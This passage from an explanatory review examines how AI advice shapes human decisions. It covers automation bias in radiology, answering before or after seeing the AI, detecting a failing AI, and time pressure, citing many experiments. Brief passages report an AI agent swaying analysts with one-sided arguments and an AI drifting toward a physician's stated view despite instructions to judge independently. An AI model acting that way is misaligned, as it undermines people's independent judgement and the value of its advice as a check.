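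Two experiments in radiology show how an AI-first workflow changes errors. Both report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that readers detect, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that they correctly clear.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Each radiologist read 20 MR scans twice, once with AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. When using the software, they had to look at its marks before the original images. On half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm.

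With the software, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds and sensitivity rose from 0.88 to 0.97. Average specificity stayed at 0.79, but novices and experts differed. Among the three least experienced readers, who had a year or less in neuroradiology, sensitivity rose from 0.69 to 1.00 while specificity fell from 0.81 to 0.66. The fall in specificity was not statistically significant (p = 0.20), which is unsurprising with three readers and 20 scans.

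The least experienced readers became less certain when the software raised a false alarm. Without the software, they were certain that there was no aneurysm at 19 of 30 spots that it wrongly marked. When they saw the software's marks, they were certain about only 7, a significant change (p = 0.002). They also recommended 21 further MRI scans for these spots, up from 9. The three most experienced readers were certain about 19 of 30 either way, yet they read 23% faster with the software.

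These experts saved time and the software's false alarms did not sway them, whereas the agent in the coin-flip trial swayed the analysts on most of their choices. One likely reason is that an experienced neuroradiologist can see from the image that a marked spot is only a loop in a vessel. The agent's option in the coin-flip trial was not wrong, so nothing in the farm data could have shown an analyst that it was.

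Some readers may follow the software without believing it. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up on a marked spot for legal reasons even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. More experience would not remove that legal pressure. This could matter a good deal in practice because only about 2% of people have an aneurysm, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the software is highly accurate.

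AI shifted radiologists' errors in the opposite direction in a breast-screening study. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists examine mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two radiologists read each scan. If either flagged it, they discussed it and then decided whether to recall the woman. They did this first without AI, and again at least six weeks later with the AI's scores and marks on the screen.

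| Readers | Reading time without and with AI | Sensitivity without and with AI | Specificity without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aneurysms, all nine readers | 179 s, 136 s | 0.88, 0.97 | 0.79, 0.79 |
| Aneurysms, three least experienced | 228 s, 164 s | 0.69, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.66 |
| Aneurysms, three most experienced | 154 s, 118 s | 0.94, 0.97 | 0.88, 0.94 |
| Breast screening | 21 s, 13 s | 0.81, 0.75 | 0.67, 0.86 |

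Reading time fell by 38%, and the radiologists recalled far fewer healthy women, but they also missed more cancers. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had previously missed but missed 39 they had previously found, a net loss of 23. The newly missed cancers were mostly in scans with subtle signs. The radiologists seldom dropped a suspicion when a scan showed several signs of cancer.

The two studies are consistent if readers move towards the software's balance of missed cases and false alarms. The aneurysm software marked many harmless spots, and the novices became more suspicious. The breast-screening software had a much higher threshold for raising an alarm than the radiologists did. On its own, it flagged 69% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women. Researchers had set its threshold to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. In the study, half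 the scans showed cancer, and without AI the radiologists flagged far more scans than the original screeners had. In ordinary screening, where radiologists and software would start from a similar balance, the software might influence radiologists much less.

The time saving is less certain in the breast-screening study than in the aneurysm study. The breast-screening readers always worked without AI first, so they may have been faster the second time because they were used to the task. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by having each reader use the software on one set of scans in each session. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also timed readers only until they decided whether to flag the scan, which left out any time spent describing the findings. They cite an earlier study in which AI lengthened reading from 63 to 72 seconds, so showing the AI's answer early does not always save time.

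### Is it a problem to follow good advice?

The radiology studies measure the AI's influence as a change in errors. That method would have found no overreliance in most of the farm analyses, because neither of the agent's possible recommendations was wrong. A reviewer who looked only for mistakes would also have missed the agent's influence. Turner worries that an analysis can have correct code and calculations and still rest on choices that its author barely considered. Herdağdelen and colleagues randomised the agent's preference, which let them measure the agent's influence without needing a right answer.

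An analyst might defend following the agent on the grounds that, when two options are equally defensible, accepting a colleague's good case for one saves time without reducing accuracy. The agent also did not deceive anyone. The analysts could read every argument it made and were free to reject it, although 新智元 quotes the researcher Alex Imas comparing the result to subliminal manipulation. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. The trial also does not show that the analysts would have accepted a bad suggestion, because the agent had no bad options to suggest.

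This reply is convincing for a single choice with small consequences, but less so for the analysis as a whole, because the four choices together largely determined whether the estimate cleared the board's threshold. The agent made a good case for one option and seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other, so the analysts often had no opposing case to weigh against it. If the coin had landed the other way, many of them would have presented the opposite choice to the board with the same confidence.

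The board hired an expert to apply experience to questions it could not settle itself, and a signed recommendation suggests that the expert did so. An analyst working alone would also have had to choose between the options, but would at least have drawn on their own knowledge. The researchers propose changes to how agents present such choices. Even an analyst who follows all of the agent's suggestions can also tell the board how the conclusion would change under the alternatives, as Turner advises. The board could then decide whether it cares more about yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost.

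## Does deciding before seeing the AI's answer protect judgement?

In the coin-flip trial, the agent usually gave its opinion before the analysts had formed their own. One remedy is to make people decide first. In several experiments, this made people less likely to adopt an AI's mistakes. But it can also lead them to ignore the AI's corrections, and it did not help doctors notice that an AI was failing. Deciding first also often takes longer.

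In a human-first workflow, a radiologist records a provisional answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, then keeps or revises her answer. Because she has to search the whole scan herself, she should anchor less on the AI, and she has her own interpretation to compare with the recommendation. But she may also cling to her answer when the AI is right. *Who Goes First?* cites research in which people who reversed their decisions felt more regret afterwards, even though reversing had improved their results.

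### What did the early experiments find?

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to predict outcomes, such as whether borrowers would repay a loan, with the help of an algorithm. Workers who made a provisional prediction before seeing the algorithm's prediction were more accurate, but *Who Goes First?* describes the gain as marginal. It also mentions a similar experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), which detected neither anchoring nor a difference in accuracy.

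Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, treated answering before seeing the AI's recommendation as one kind of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick, habitual decisions. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is, and rarely examine each recommendation and its explanation.

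The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had a similar flavour but less carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they gave their own answer first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

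| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people who saw a wrong suggestion still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing also did not raise overall accuracy, because people resisted good suggestions too, which roughly cancelled the gain from resisting bad ones. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures in the table imply that when it was right, people picked the correct ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without.

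The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment supports making people stop and think, but it does not show that a required first answer works better than a delay or a button.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale) but not more mentally demanding. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose its software based on doctors' preferences could therefore end up with the version that protects them least against the AI's errors.

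Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the second increase was not significant. The share who got the ingredient right, regardless of the replacement, rose by similar amounts in the two groups, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

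### Do experts revise their first answers?

Online workers have little reason to defend their opinion of a photographed meal, but professionals may be more attached to their diagnoses. In *Who Goes First?*, veterinary radiologists each judged 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. Eight made a provisional diagnosis first, and they seldom changed it after seeing the AI's answers.

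Final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the human-first group. The gap looks small partly because most of the 33 findings were absent from any given image, and readers and the AI usually agreed that they were absent. When the AI flagged a finding, AI-first readers reported it 71% of the time and human-first readers 65%. As an earlier section described, AI-first readers agreed with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

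The human-first readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional judgements. They revised about 5% of the judgements that conflicted with the AI's. In 47 of the 70 changes they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they dropped a finding that the AI had not flagged.

Many of the answers they kept were probably wrong. The AI alone was right on 94% of findings and the human-first readers on 90%. Each finding has two possible answers, so these figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two thirds of the remaining disagreements. But the radiologists had some reason to doubt its flags, since only 52% of the findings it flagged were present. A finding counted as present if at least half of a panel of specialists had reported it, and those specialists often disagreed with one another.

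Human-first readers were also less likely to treat disagreement with the AI as a warning. The researchers asked participants when they would want a colleague's opinion. For findings that the reader reported but the AI had not flagged, AI-first readers wanted one 11% of the time and human-first readers 6%. For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. The rates varied widely between individuals, and some never asked for a second opinion.

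The human-first group found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group, but the experiment was small and the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.11). *Who Goes First?* suggests that returning to a finished diagnosis is like recovering from an interruption. A radiologist who has just finished may not think it worthwhile to reconsider 33 findings.

Other clinicians have been far more willing to revise their diagnoses. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before seeing an AI's answer. Their diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases, and they switched to the AI's in 79% of them. Professors of ear medicine switched 66% of the time and senior residents 84%. The final diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where clinicians switched and 32% of those where they rejected the AI's answer. The acceptance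 rates in the earlier worked example, 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong advice, came from *Beyond AI advice* and fall between the rates in the two experiments.

How firmly people stick to their first answer varies by task. One likely reason for the difference is that the ear specialists had a single main diagnosis to reconsider, and when they disagreed with the AI, it was right at least three quarters of the time.

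Deciding first does not prevent people from anchoring on the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants made numerical estimates before and after seeing an AI's. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate (a weight of advice of 0.51), whether or not doing so would improve their own. People can therefore still change an estimate substantially after recording it. This does not mean the participants were careless, since moving halfway is sensible when someone cannot tell which of two equally good estimates is closer to the truth.

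### Does a first answer help people notice a failing AI?

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 doctors with more experience. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal while watching a visual display of the sound. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to see the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

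The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In fact, they had set its answers to become less accurate as the sounds went on. It was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Participants' final accuracy fell with the AI's, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI, so they must have rejected some of its errors. Their final answers in those blocks were still less accurate than the human-first group's initial answers.

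The researchers had predicted that answering first would help, but the human-first group was right on 52% of the sounds in the last block, compared with 65% for the AI-first group. Individual scores varied a lot, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives the AI-first group's 13-point lead a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 percentage points. The result is good evidence that answering first gave no large benefit, but weak evidence that it did harm.

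The human-first group's first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the experiment. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so everyone whose first answer was correct then saw the AI contradict it. Final accuracy fell below first-answer accuracy because people abandoned correct first answers.

Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants, three people in each group, said without being asked that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 42% of the AI-first group and 33% of the human-first group said they had noticed a decline.

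Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the doctors doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the human-first group, confidence in the first answers fell even though their accuracy did not. The drop was significant by the third block, whereas trust in the AI had not fallen significantly until the fourth. The trials did not reveal the correct diagnoses, so a doctor who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system could reasonably blame her own hearing. The researchers call this explanation tentative. Across both groups, confidence in the final answers and trust in the AI fell by about the same amount, from 3.4 to 3.0 on five-point scales, so the argument depends on which fell sooner.

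The last block is also hard to interpret because the researchers deliberately paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording. They intended the mismatch as an extra clue that the system had broken down, but they cannot separate its effect from that of the AI's wrong answers. The human-first group's first answers held up reasonably well with the same mismatched material, so the mismatch alone probably did not make the sounds much harder to classify.

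A system that is always wrong is also unusual. Half of the recordings were normal, so software that guessed at random would still have been right about half the time, as in the third block. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline. Participants also had little of the other patient information a doctor would normally have, and 46% reported no professional experience.

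The recorded first answers could still have exposed the failure to someone else. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time on their own and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree with the AI in 30% of cases if it is 90% accurate, and in 75% if it is always wrong. A hospital that tracked the disagreement rate would see the jump without knowing the correct diagnoses. An AI-first workflow doesn't leave this record, because the AI has already influenced the doctors' answers.

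In an experiment with trainee teachers, requiring them to answer before they saw the AI's recommendation made them less susceptible to misleading advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave them written descriptions of classroom situations and asked them to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One description was of a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that this pupil was not engaged.

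| Trainee teachers | Human-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and reason both correct, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Plan and reason both correct, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |

The benefit was clear when the advice was misleading, but the difference was not significant when the advice was good. These trainees resisted bad advice better than the doctors, possibly because they could reread the description and find the detail that contradicted the advice, while it is harder to find such a detail in a heart sound. A weakness of the experiment is that "correct" meant agreement with a panel of seven experts, and the same panel reviewed both the answers and the recommendations.

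### Does deciding first always take longer?

In radiology, deciding before seeing the AI's answer usually does protect judgement. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment* (Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 17 studies of AI for lung nodules, small growths that can be an early sign of cancer. In the studies that measured time, concurrent reading (the AI-first workflow) was 11 to 30% faster than reading without AI, while second reading (the human-first workflow) was 11 to 26% slower. Two of the studies, Hsu and colleagues (2021) and Hu and colleagues (2022), tested both workflows.

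| | Without AI | Concurrent reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu: time per scan | 156 s | 124 s | 197 s |
| Hsu: share of nodules found | 64% | 80% | 82% |
| Hu: time per scan | 235 s | 165 s | 294 s |
| Hu: share of nodules found | 44% | 65% | 67% |

Most of the improvement came from having the AI at all. Compared with concurrent reading, making radiologists read first added about 2 percentage points of sensitivity but took 59% more time in one study and 78% more in the other. Ewals and colleagues consider concurrent reading much more feasible because radiologists' schedules are full. Gleeson, Revel and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, also describe concurrent reading as faster and only slightly less accurate, but warn that the data are limited and the results vary.

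A human first reader can also save time. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, Nair, Screaton and colleagues (2017) studied four radiologists in a UK lung-screening trial. For some scans, a radiographer (a member of staff who takes the images) had already marked possible nodules. The radiologist accepted, corrected or deleted these marks, then searched for missed nodules.

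With the radiographers' marks, radiologists' average reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes and the share of nodules found rose from 77.5% to 90.8%, but false alarms rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. This is much the same pattern as with AI. Total person-time may well have risen, though, because the radiographers had to read the scans first, which software can do without using anyone's time.

The veterinary radiologists are the main exception. They averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image in the two workflows. With only 19 people, who differed greatly in speed, the experiment could have missed a difference of more than a minute. The second look may also have added little time only because the human-first readers often spent very little time on the AI's answers.

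Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 general physicians working on difficult written cases to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either from the start or after giving their own assessment. Cases took an average of 631 seconds when physicians used the AI from the start and 688 seconds when they gave their own assessment first, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the average for those who gave their own assessment first rose to 723 seconds and the difference became significant.

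Yan's trainee teachers even took somewhat longer in the AI-first workflow, but that group also had an extra step, rereading the case. Together, the experiments suggest that deciding first adds more time when the AI would otherwise do much of the searching, as it does with lung nodules, than when people have to read the whole case anyway.

### When is a required first answer worthwhile?

Whether deciding first is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Half of the recommendations in Yan's experiment were misleading, far more than most useful systems would produce. Deciding first raised accuracy by 16 percentage points on misleading recommendations and lowered it by 1 point on good ones. If both figures are right, deciding first improves overall accuracy whenever more than about 6% of recommendations are misleading. But the results are also consistent with a loss of roughly 12 points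 on good recommendations, which would put the threshold above 40%.

Even with a fallible AI, answering first helps only if people can tell which disagreements to take seriously. The trainee teachers could go back to written evidence. The doctors listening to heart sounds had little to go on besides their own confidence and the AI's advertised accuracy, and many gave up correct answers. The veterinary radiologists kept nearly all their answers, although the AI was probably right more often than they were. For them, answering first mostly made them hold more firmly to their opinions. *Who Goes First?* proposes asking people for a reason whenever they overrule a confident AI on an important finding. This would at least make them look at the disagreement.

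Deciding first might also preserve skill, which would be a reason to accept some loss of speed, but the evidence so far is thin. Yan tested the trainee teachers again about two weeks later without AI. Those who had decided first got 47% right and those who had seen the AI's answer first got 41%, but the difference was not significant, and a single session is unlikely to change anyone's skill much.

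Seeing the human's answer first can also influence the AI's. In a study by Everett and colleagues, physicians in the human-first group pasted their own assessment into the AI along with the case. Although the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view, the transcripts suggested that its analysis leaned towards what the physician had written. A physician could then mistake the AI's agreement for an independent second opinion. The two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, at 82% for human-first and 85% for AI-first, but the human-first group did significantly worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. Giving the AI only the case and comparing the two answers afterwards would remove this source of shared error.

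## How does time pressure change the use of AI advice?

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer often takes extra time, which many people who use AI advice don't have. Haste usually makes people's own judgement less accurate, but it is less clear that it makes them follow the AI more. In an experiment with pathologists, a countdown slightly increased the weight they gave an AI's estimates. In a larger experiment with reasoning puzzles, a time limit did not make people consult the AI or follow it more often.

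### Deadlines, saved time and delays

An external deadline limits how long a person can take, as when an emergency department needs a scan read within ten minutes. Finishing sooner with an AI's help is different, because the person may have less work left to do. An interface can also delay the AI's recommendation to give the person time to think, as with the 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues tested. Under a deadline, such a delay uses up some of the available time.

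Finishing early therefore doesn't mean that people hurried. Benk's participants, for example, answered faster with recommendations than with the hypothesis-driven design, but were no worse at telling positive cases from negative ones. Hurrying should make people less accurate, and a simple model shows why.

### A model of hurried decisions

In the drift-diffusion model, a person choosing between two answers gathers evidence bit by bit. Each piece is noisy, so the running total wanders, but on average it drifts towards the right answer. The person responds when the total reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) explain in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* that waiting longer lets random fluctuations average out. Someone in a hurry moves the boundaries closer together, which produces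 faster answers but makes noise more likely to carry the total to the wrong boundary.

A model can represent a bias towards one answer by starting the total nearer to that answer's boundary. It can represent advice in the same way, as a bias towards the answer the AI recommends.

Let a be the distance between the boundaries and z the distance from the wrong boundary to the starting point. If the drift and the noise are both set to 1, then:

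chance of a right answer = (1 − e^(−2z)) / (1 − e^(−2a))

Suppose an unhurried person has a = 2 and starts halfway, at z = 1. Her accuracy is (1 − e^(−2)) / (1 − e^(−4)) = 0.865 / 0.982, or 88%. When she hurries, a and z both halve and her accuracy falls to 73%. Her average decision time, which in this model is a times her accuracy, minus z, falls by about 70%. Now suppose advice moves her starting point by 0.2 towards the answer it recommends.

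| | No advice | Wrong advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unhurried** (a = 2, z = 1 without advice) | 88% | 81% | 93% |
| **Hurried** (a = 1, z = 0.5 without advice) | 73% | 52% | 87% |

The same wrong advice lowers the decision-maker's accuracy by 7 percentage points when she has time and by 21 when she is hurried. It shifts her 0.2 toward the wrong boundary, which is a fifth of the distance when she has time and two fifths when she is hurried. But right advice also helps her more when she is hurried. If the AI is right 85% of the time, its advice raises her accuracy from 88% to 91% when she has time and from 73% to 82% when she is hurried. In both cases the advice breaks even if the AI is right about 60% of the time, so haste alone does not make a useful AI harmful.

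These numbers are only an illustration, based on the assumption that advice gives hurried and unhurried people the same head start. Haste might instead lead people to rely on advice more or to ignore it.

### Does advice really work like a head start?

Researchers have fitted related models to decisions made with automated advice, and the evidence for a head start is weak. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues had 24 people judge whether pairs of aircraft would come too close to each other. Each person made 2,400 judgements, with up to eight seconds for each. For half of the judgements, they had a decision aid that was right 90% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves.

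The researchers used a race model, in which evidence for each answer builds up separately and the first answer to reach its threshold is chosen. Advice mainly slowed the build-up of evidence for the answer it opposed. They also tried a version in which advice could give its own answer a head start, but the data did not support it.

| Aircraft judgements | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
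| Accuracy, aid right | 89% | 94% |
| Accuracy, aid wrong | 89% | 73% |
| Time for a correct answer, aid right | 2.03 s | 2.08 s |
| Time for a correct answer, aid wrong | 2.02 s | 2.48 s |

Right advice improved accuracy but saved no time, and wrong advice slowed people down. The researchers therefore warn that an imperfect aid may delay urgent work. But their scoring penalised accepting wrong advice nine times as heavily as rejecting right advice. They had told participants that the penalty for accepting wrong advice would be much larger, which gave everyone a strong reason to keep looking at the aircraft. The task also required no searching, and searching is where AI saves radiologists much of their time.

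In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) ran a second test, using X-rays, in two experiments with 46 people each. Participants agreed or disagreed with advice about whether a bone was broken. They responded 90 milliseconds more slowly in the first experiment and 47 milliseconds more slowly in the second when they believed the advice came from an AI rather than from people. In the fitted model, this delay reflected greater caution, in the form of higher thresholds.

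The researchers also report a head start for agreeing with advice, whatever its source. However, its estimated size depended on whether the advice was right, and in the second experiment it reversed for correct advice. A true head start could not depend on this, because participants could not know whether the advice was right before examining the image. *A race to belief* (2025) fitted a diffusion model to a different choice, whether to rely on an AI or a human informant, and estimated a starting point of 0.52, where 0.5 favours neither.

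None of these results comes from comparing people with and without time pressure, so they don't show whether time pressure increases the effect of wrong advice. The experiments that imposed deadlines measured the effect of time pressure on behaviour directly.

### What do people do with a chatbot and 30 seconds?

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Each participant answered seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

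Participants could consult a chatbot while solving puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, chosen at random, with a short explanation for each. In the first experiment, which had no time limit, people without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71% right when its answer was right and about 32% when its answer was wrong. They opened it on just over half of the puzzles and followed its wrong answers 80% of the time.

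Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The follow rates alone don't prove a lack of scrutiny, because someone who reads the explanation carefully and finds it convincing will also adopt the answer.

In the second experiment, all 485 participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which was placed at random. Slightly under half had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and the others had no time limit. Repeat users in the table are people who opened the chatbot at least twice.

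| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | 54% | 50% |
| Followed it when it was right, after opening it | 80% | 67% |
| Followed it when it was wrong, after opening it | 75% | 72% |
| Correct on the puzzle without a chatbot | 47% | 33% |
| Correct, repeat users, chatbot right | 80% | 71% |
| Correct, repeat users, chatbot wrong | 20% | 12% |

Shaw and Nave expected the deadline to increase reliance on the chatbot, but people opened it slightly less often and did not follow it more. The deadline also did not magnify the effect of the advice. Among repeat users, accuracy was 60 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice when there was no deadline, and 59 points higher when there was one. By contrast, haste roughly triples this gap in the drift-diffusion example. One possible reason is that people who opened the chatbot mostly adopted its whole answer,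 so they had little reasoning of their own for haste to disrupt.

Participants also had to type a question and read the reply within the 30 seconds, and unanswered puzzles counted as wrong. Some people who seemed to reject the chatbot's right answers may have run out of time. A recommendation already on the screen would not take this extra time, so the result may not apply to a radiologist whose software has marked the scan before she opens it.

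Shaw and Nave conclude that an accurate AI reduces the effect of time pressure. Under a deadline, scores fell 9 points among repeat users when the chatbot was right and 14 points among people answering without it. But repeat users chose to consult the chatbot, so they may differ from other people in other ways. Across all participants, the deadline lowered scores by 13.5 points whether or not an accurate chatbot was available, though using it may have helped some of them.

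### Can incentives and feedback make people more careful?

The third experiment gave 450 people unlimited time. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% versus 88%), so they were more selective and not just more suspicious.

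| Correct answers | Control group | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without a chatbot | 42% | 64% |
| Chatbot right | 69% | 81% |
| Chatbot wrong | 31% | 46% |

Wrong advice still lowered puzzle scores by about 12 points in the control group and about 19 in the motivated group, compared with working without the chatbot. The drop was larger in the motivated group because incentives and feedback raised scores without the chatbot more than they raised scores with wrong advice.

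The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. This matters because a hospital can reward careful work, but it often cannot tell a doctor within seconds whether a diagnosis was right. Participants also had no deadline, so the experiment does not show whether motivated people would stay selective when hurried.

### Does a countdown change experts' judgement?

The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had much less time. The 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. These estimates matter because some DNA tests may miss a mutation if tumour cells make up less than 25% of the sample.

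An estimate counted as automation bias when the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the expert then moved to the wrong side too. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7% each. But the errors in these cases appeared to be larger with the countdown, with final estimates off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it.

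This is weak evidence because each group had only 19 cases. The researchers did not test the difference, and a rough calculation from their figures puts its 95% confidence interval at about −4 to 21 points. So few cases also cannot rule out a moderate change in how often automation bias occurs.

The measure of reliance used nearly all of the estimates, so it is more informative. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). This increase is about as large as the estimated difference between experts in neighbouring bands of experience, such as under 5 years and 5 to 10 years. However, the measure counts any change from the first estimate as reliance, even a move away from the AI's estimate. Hurried estimates are probably noisier, which could raise the score. But a separate analysis that accounted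 for direction also found a larger weight on the AI's estimate with the countdown (0.48) than without it (0.41).

Leaning more on the AI did not make the hurried experts less accurate than they had been on their own.

| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Experts who used the AI under a countdown made smaller errors than experts who had neither the AI nor a countdown. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because the round with the AI always came second. The countdown seemed to reduce accuracy less when experts had the AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46).

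Pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting, as it does for people who supervise many AI agents, and rarely from a ten-second limit on each case. A pathologist with a long queue can choose which cases to hurry, while participants in the experiment had ten seconds for every image, easy or hard.

### Is a slower assistant safer?

Designers of AI systems sometimes have to choose between a quick answer and a more reliable one. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a virtual-reality task. Seventeen people watched a dark landscape from a drone and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. A coloured marker showed the AI's answer. The fast assistant answered immediately and was right 78% of the time, while the slow one took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

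| Participants' accuracy | Fast assistant | Slow assistant |
|---|---|---|
| When the assistant was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| When the assistant was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |

Weighting these figures by how often each assistant was right puts people's overall accuracy at about 79% with the fast assistant and 87% with the slow one. With the fast assistant, people were about 1 percentage point more accurate than it was alone. With the slow one, they were about 3 points less accurate than it was alone. About half of the gap between 79% and 87% arises because the slow assistant was wrong less often, and the rest because people were more accurate with it, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

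When the fast assistant gave wrong advice on a two-way choice, people were still right 50% of the time. If they had complied blindly, their accuracy would have been close to zero, so Baker and colleagues' explanation of the errors as "blind compliance" is too strong.

The experiment also cannot show that speed caused the difference, because speed and reliability changed together. There is some reason to think that timing mattered, since people would normally be expected to follow a less reliable assistant less, yet they did worse when the fast one was wrong. A late marker lets people look at the object first, much as a required first answer does, but it may also have come too late to influence people who had already pressed the button. The description of the experiment adds further doubt, because one passage divides the six blocks of trials between the two assistants and another divides them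 between low and high workload.

Baker and colleagues also combined the participants' answers into simulated teams. When the assistant was wrong, teams of eight reached 74% accuracy with the fast assistant and 100% with the slow one. They argue that an instant wrong cue leads everyone to make the same mistake, so their errors are no longer statistically independent and a vote cannot correct them. This is plausible, but the 100% figure is based on little data, because an assistant that is 90% reliable gives only about 15 wrong cues in 150 trials, and every simulated team drew on the same 17 people's responses to them.

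Slow advice can also arrive after the decision. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants received recommendations partway through written cases of time-critical medical events. In 139 of the 203 instances with a correct recommendation, they had settled on their final answer before the recommendation appeared, and 51 of those answers were wrong. One participant said that the recommendation mostly confirmed what they had already planned. Delaying advice to protect independent judgement may therefore mean that people no longer use it.

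### Why do the studies disagree?

Researchers disagree about how settled the question is. *Offloading Score* (2026) describes the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools as robust. It uses this effect to validate a new measure of reliance on AI, by checking whether programmers score higher when they have one hour for a task than when they have four. *Stuck on Suggestions* calls earlier findings mixed, citing Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people depended more on automation when time was short, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that they depended on it less.

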